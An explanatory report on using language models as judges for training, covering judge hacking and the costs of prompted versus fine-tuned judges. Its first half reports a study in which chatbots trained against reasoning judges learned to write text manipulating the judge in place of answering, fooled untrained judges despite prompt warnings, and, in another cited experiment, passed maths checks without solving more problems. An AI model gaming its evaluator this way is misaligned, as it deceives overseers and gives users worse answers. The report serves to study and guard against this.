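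*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* studied trained judges as a training signal, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. The reference judge scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning before going through reinforcement learning.

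Training greatly improved agreement with the reference judge. Krippendorff's alpha for Qwen3-14B without reasoning rose from 0.417 to 0.878. In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 90.0% without reasoning and from 85.0% to 94.8% with it. By the usual standards, the trained judges would all count as excellent.

The researchers then used the judges to train three small chatbots, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps. Chatbots trained with judges that did not reason eventually got close to the highest possible score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot didn't prevent it either.

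The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, since scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with those from the training judge. After about 700 to 1,000 steps, the scores began to rise much faster. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama chatbot trained this way and found that it had learned to exploit the judge. In every case, it wrote text designed to convince the judge that its response deserved a high score, instead of answering the request.

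The same tricks worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a prompted GPT-4.1, the chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama chatbot, trained against the pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

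### Why good agreement gave no warning

The agreement scores did not even put the judges in the right order:

| Qwen3 judge | Agreement (alpha) | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written rubrics | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | No |
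| 4B, reasoning copied first | 0.859 | Yes, through exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning copied first | 0.893 | Yes, through exploitation |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most closely with gpt-oss-120b but failed as a training signal. The two 4B judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to almost the same degree as each other, but using them as training signals led to quite different results.

One reason is that an agreement test measures average errors on ordinary answers, while reinforcement learning searches for the answers that a judge overrates most. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains something that fools the judge. The agreement test had 738 examples, so it would have only about a 7% chance of including such an answer. A training run of 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers per step would produce about 120 of them, even if they never became more common.

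But training a chatbot on the judge's scores would make such deceptive answers more common. Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to a request, and the judge gives the deceptive one a 9 and the other seven a 6 each. Under the GRPO formula, the deceptive answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore makes the deceptive answer more frequent in later steps, until most of the answers the judge scores are unlike any in its test set.

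The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, had its own weaknesses, and measuring agreement with it can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. Copying its reasoning may have given the smaller judges some of the same weaknesses. A chatbot that learned to fool them could then also fool gpt-oss-120b, which would explain why the chatbot's scores stayed high. The researchers instead emphasise that access to the reference judge's reasoning made the smaller judges more effective. Both explanations could be partly true, but the high scores in the table are not evidence of better answers.

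Even an accurate judge gives no useful reward when it scores all the answers to a request equally. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often this happens, separately from the judge's accuracy, and checks how well the trained model performs. A developer can measure the share of requests with such ties before training begins.

Two other findings suggest that the problem is general. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), weaker judges within the same model family were easier to exploit quickly, as the smaller non-reasoning Qwen3 judges were. The paper also discusses an experiment by Zhou (2026) in which models learned to pass a judge's checks on school maths problems more often without solving more of them correctly. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

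The most dependable protection is a measure of success that does not rely on a language model's opinion. For maths or code, a program can check the results. For other tasks, people should regularly read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, especially after scores rise suddenly. A second judge may catch some problems, but the March 2026 experiment shows why its approval isn't enough. If the training judge's scores rise while human ratings stay flat or fall, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. The developer can then add the deceptive answers to the judge's training data with low scores, although the chatbot may find other weaknesses in the judge.

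### What a prompted judge can avoid

A prompted judge largely avoids the first problem, since its developer only has to edit the prompt and general-purpose models usually follow the new instructions. When a new chatbot appears, the developer can immediately replace the old examples with a few labelled pairs of its answers. This helps if tasks change often, but examples can also make the verdicts worse, as they did for GPT-4 in the 2024 tests.

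Better answers are also harder for prompted judges to compare. The untrained models in Singh and colleagues' study lost as much on strong answers as the trained ones did. *JudgeBench* reports a more extreme case, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only a prompt, was right on 64.3% of the pairs GPT-4o had written but only 44.8% of the pairs it had written itself. The other four models in that comparison also did worse on Claude's pairs, though by much less. Showing a judge new examples can teach it what recent answers look like, but can't give it the knowledge to find a mistake it would make itself.

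Prompted judges can be exploited too. The trained chatbots fooled GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which were both prompted judges. The researchers also trained chatbots using Qwen3-4B as the judge, with reasoning but no fine-tuning. The scores Qwen3-4B gave rose quickly, while those from gpt-oss-120b improved little. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already included a warning about answers written to manipulate the judge. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to describe the trick they had found, but gpt-oss-120b still gave those answers high scores.

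## What each judge costs to set up, run and maintain

Both kinds of judge need labels, staff time and occasional renewal, but in different amounts. This table lists the costs, assuming that one person's label for one pair costs $2:

| Cost | Prompted judge with 32 examples | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels (400 pairs, two people each) | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Labels to learn from | $64 | $4,000 for 2,000 pairs |
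| Training compute | None | About $5 to $50 per run |
| Staff time | Writing and testing the prompt | The same, plus perhaps $2,000 for data, training and deployment |
| Running | Tokens, including the examples | Tokens or the rent of a GPU |
| Renewal | New examples and a new test | New labels, another training run and a new test |

The price of a label depends mostly on how long it takes and who gives it. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, which comes to $4.80 per label at an assumed $150 an hour. A crowd worker who took as long at $15 an hour would cost 48 cents per label. Recruitment, training and discarded labels add to both figures.

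### What a training run costs

The computing for a small LoRA run is cheap. Including both orders of each pair turns 2,000 pairs into 4,000 examples. At 1,000 tokens per example and three training passes, the run processes 12 million tokens. *Models & Pricing*, from the LoRA training provider Thinking Machines, lists a rate of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B in November 2026, so the run would cost $5.28. The same run would cost about $9 with gpt-oss-120B and $49 with Qwen3.8-27B. The 120B model is cheaper than the 27B model because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of them.

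Checking the model during training adds a little. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* gives the formula that this company, which trains and hosts open models, uses for its bills:

tokens billed = passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens.

Testing 500 development pairs in both orders after each pass would add 3 million tokens to the 12 million.

Reinforcement learning costs more than supervised training because the model has to write judgments before it can learn from them. If it writes eight judgments of 500 tokens for each of the 4,000 examples, one pass would cost about $33 at Thinking Machines' prices for Qwen3-8B, compared with $1.76 for a supervised pass. Even several passes would cost much less than the $4,000 of labels.

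### Closed models that developers can still train

Fine-tuning a closed model has become harder. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped offering fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and it will stop accepting training jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is shut down. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, so a judge trained from it on the last permitted day would work for about a week.

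Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 would also be poor value. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens, or $300 for the run above. Using the fine-tuned model then costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for the much newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

Google still offers supervised fine-tuning, described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The software company Tessl reports that enterprise customers can also fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* lists the same 2025 per-token price for a tuned Gemini model as for its base model. At such prices, fine-tuning saves money only if it lets the developer remove examples from the prompt or switch to a smaller model.

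A provider may also retire a model before customers can fine-tune its replacement. In a 2026 forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer described running a service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model due to shut down on June 17. At the time, Google did not offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model.

### The price of a judgment in both orders

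Take the same prompt lengths as before, 1,000 tokens per call plus 1,000 for each labelled example, and suppose the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a verdict. The table gives the cost in dollars of 1,000 judgments, each run in both orders. It uses the standard prices of OpenAI and Anthropic's *Pricing* from September to December 2026:

| Prompted judge | No examples | 32 examples, no caching | 32 examples, cached |
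|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $56 | $568 | $82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $28 | $284 | $41 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $14 | $142 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.70 | $7.10 | $1.34 |

A trained Qwen3-8B that reads no examples and writes only a letter would cost $0.39 at Thinking Machines' token prices. But the company's beta service for production use runs only its own Inkling models, so a developer would have to host this judge elsewhere.

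Without examples, reasoning accounts for most of the cost, including $10 of the $14 for Sol. With 32 examples and no caching, Sol's total rises to $142, of which $128 is for the examples.

Caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores the processed start of a prompt and charges less when another call begins with the same text. For Sol, a cached token costs a twentieth of the normal input price. To get this discount on the examples, they have to come first and stay identical, with the new pair at the end. A judge that retrieves different examples for every pair loses the discount and costs about seven times as much as one with a fixed set. Retrieval barely beat random examples in Es's test, so it would rarely be worth the extra money.

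Storing text in the cache costs a little more than ordinary input. Sol's price is $2.50 per million tokens for 30 minutes, so storing 32 examples costs 8 cents. This hardly matters if hundreds of judgments follow. If pairs arrive hours apart, the developer pays this for each pair, but the judge can still reuse the stored text when it sees the pair in the second order. Judging a pair in both orders then costs 9.7 cents, compared with 14.2 cents without caching.

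Providers price long prompts differently. Google also charges by the hour to store text, and storing 32 examples for Gemini 3.7 Flash costs 1.6 cents an hour. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. About 100 examples of this length would exceed that limit.

Developers who can wait for results can also use batch processing, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer at half price. The discount applies to cached tokens too.

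### Hosting a trained judge

Companies often serve popular open models to many customers at once and charge by the token, but a developer's fine-tuned model may need a dedicated GPU. Together AI bills for dedicated GPUs by the minute, even when the judge is not in use. Wyse's *together ai*, a third-party record of the company's prices in April 2026, lists one H100 GPU from $3.99 an hour.

The cost per judgment is the GPU's hourly rent divided by the number of judgments it makes per hour. At 10,000 two-order judgments an hour, each one costs 0.04 cents, about the same as at Thinking Machines' token price. An H100 running an 8B model that writes only a letter should manage this rate, since it requires processing only about 5,600 tokens a second. But if the GPU runs all day for only 1,000 judgments, each one costs 9.6 cents, more than a judgment from GPT-6.2 Astra prompted without examples.

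A developer with occasional work is therefore better off collecting the pairs and renting a GPU for a few hours to judge them together. A judge that must be available at any moment needs a GPU all year, which costs about $35,000, enough for about 1.7 million judgments from Sol with cached examples. A university or company with spare GPUs can avoid the rent. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes training an adapter on Together AI's service, then downloading it and running it on a local cluster.

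Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), a vendor's account of its own experiment, reports that a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120B beat GPT-5.2 at a fifteenth of the cost. The company trained the model with DPO and LoRA on 5,407 pairs, which took about 1.5 hours. The cost figure uses Together AI's token prices for gpt-oss-120B and apparently leaves out the dedicated hosting that a fine-tuned version would need.

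The accuracy claim is weak too. The trained judge was right on 186 of 297 test cases and GPT-5.2 on 183. Qwen3 235B also got 186 right (62.6%) before training, but its accuracy fell to 61.3% afterwards. The company trained both models to prefer good responses to bad ones, not correct judgments to wrong ones, which may be one reason for the mixed results.

### When training pays for itself

If the two judges are equally accurate, the number of judgments at which training breaks even is

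N = F / (c_p − c_t).

F is the extra set-up cost of training, c_p is the price of a two-order judgment from the prompted judge, and c_t is the price from the trained judge.

Suppose the developer needs 2,000 extra labels at $2 each, $200 of computing and $2,000 of staff time, so F is $6,200. If the prompted judge costs 2 cents per judgment and the trained one 0.2 cents, training saves 1.8 cents per judgment and pays for itself after about 344,000 judgments.

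At the prices above, $50 would pay for several training runs on Qwen3-8B, which lowers F to $6,050. The trained judge costs about 0.04 cents per judgment if its GPU stays busy. This gives the following break-even points:

| Prompted judge | No examples | 32 examples, no caching | 32 examples, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 109,000 | 11,000 | 74,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 219,000 | 21,000 | 150,000 |
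| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 445,000 | 43,000 | 302,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.5 million | 900,000 | 6.4 million |

Caching the prompt raises the break-even point for Sol from 43,000 to 302,000 judgments, so a comparison with an uncached prompt greatly overstates the savings from training. The choice of prompted model matters even more. If Luna or Haiku is accurate enough, hardly any developer would save money by training. Letting the trained judge write 500 tokens of reasoning only raises the cached figure for Sol from 302,000 to 312,000.

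A team that compares 1,000 pairs a month would take 37 years to reach 445,000 judgments. Training a chatbot against the judge can pass that number in a single run, since 1,200 steps can need over 1.2 million scores. However, a cheap judge without reasoning is easy to exploit in this role.

Labels and staff time make up nearly all of F, so cheaper computing would hardly change the break-even point, but cheaper labels would lower it. GPT-6.2 Astra could label the 2,000 pairs for about $112, which would reduce F to $2,162 and the cached break-even point for Sol to 108,000 judgments. However, the trained judge might then copy Astra's biases, and the developer would still need human labels to test it.

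### Renewing the judge

A trained judge has to earn back its cost before the next retraining. If the developer retrains twice a year at the full price of $6,050, each version must make 302,000 judgments in six months, or about 1,700 a day, to break even against Sol with cached examples. Retraining may cost less if most of the old labels are still useful. With 500 new labels, $50 of computing and $500 of staff time, it would cost $1,550, and the judge would break even at about 420 judgments a day.

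A prompted judge also has to be updated, often when the provider retires its model. OpenAI will shut down the first version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but announced GPT-4.1's shutdown only three months ahead. The developer then has to test the replacement model on labelled pairs and perhaps rewrite the prompt. Optimising a prompt automatically needn't cost much. Kleinkop and colleagues' most accurate set-up for Gemma 4 used 18.7 million tokens, which would cost under $10 at Luna's prices.

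A developer who has downloaded the weights of an open model can keep running it indefinitely, but a training service that rents out the same model can stop offering it. Thinking Machines, for example, retired 19 models on June 12, 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and customers can no longer train or run them there.

### Falling model prices

The break-even formula assumes that prices stay the same, but the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

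Suppose the prompted judge's price falls this fast because the developer keeps switching to cheaper, equally accurate models, while the trained judge's price stays the same. In the first example, the prompted judge's price would fall from 2 cents to 0.2 cents in about 11 months, after which the trained judge would save nothing.

If the judge makes V judgments a year and prices fall by a factor of g each year, the total saving up to that point is

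V × [ (c_p − c_t) / ln g − c_t × T ], where T = ln(c_p / c_t) / ln g.

T is the time in years until the two prices are equal. With g = 13, T is 0.90 and the total saving is about half a cent times the number of judgments the judge makes per year. To recover $6,200, the judge would have to make about 1.19 million judgments a year. Making 344,000 a year would pay for training in one year if prices stayed constant, but with g = 13 the developer would recover only about $1,800.

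Epoch AI measured prices for maths, science and games such as chess, so prices for judging could fall at quite a different rate. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the research, says that the fall slowed over two years from 66% a quarter to 32%. At 32% a quarter, prices fall 4.7-fold a year, and the judge would need about 714,000 judgments a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and cites earlier work that found a rate of 24.5 on one maths test and 3.2 on another.

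A model's price can also rise. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027. Thinking Machines charges $0.195 per million input tokens for Qwen3-8B, up from $0.13 in January 2026 according to skills.sh's *tinker training cost*. The large savings come from changing models. OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and GPT-6 Luna cost half as much a month later. Each change requires testing the judge again, which reduces the saving for a developer with few comparisons. A developer could also move the trained judge to a cheaper base model, but would have to train it again.

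### When accuracy is worth more than the running cost

The price of a judgment is often small compared with the cost of getting it wrong. If a wrong verdict costs L dollars on average, and a_t and a_p are the accuracies of the trained and prompted judges, the break-even point becomes

N = F / [ (c_p − c_t) + L × (a_t − a_p) ].

For unmarked advertisements in *LLMAdBench*, the trained Qwen3-8B agreed with people 5.4 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 did. If a wrong verdict costs $1, this saves an average of 5.4 cents per comparison. If GPT-6 Luna is as accurate as GPT-5.4 on this task, training would pay for itself after about 111,000 judgments, compared with 19.5 million if lower running costs were the only benefit.

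The cost of an error can be just the price of having a person check doubtful verdicts. If a better judge reduces the share of pairs that need a $2 human label from 20% to 15%, it saves 10 cents per comparison, about seven times the price of a two-order judgment from Sol without examples.

Lower accuracy can also cancel the savings. Replacing Sol prompted without examples with a trained judge saves about 1.4 cents per judgment. If the trained judge is two percentage points less accurate and each error costs $1, the extra errors cost 2 cents per judgment, so the developer never recovers the cost of training.

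The developer could also spend the money on a stronger prompted judge. Using Astra instead of Sol, both without examples, costs 4.2 cents more per judgment, so the $6,050 needed for training would cover the difference on about 144,000 judgments. If each error costs $1, the switch is worthwhile when Astra is at least 4.2 percentage points more accurate on the developer's own test pairs.
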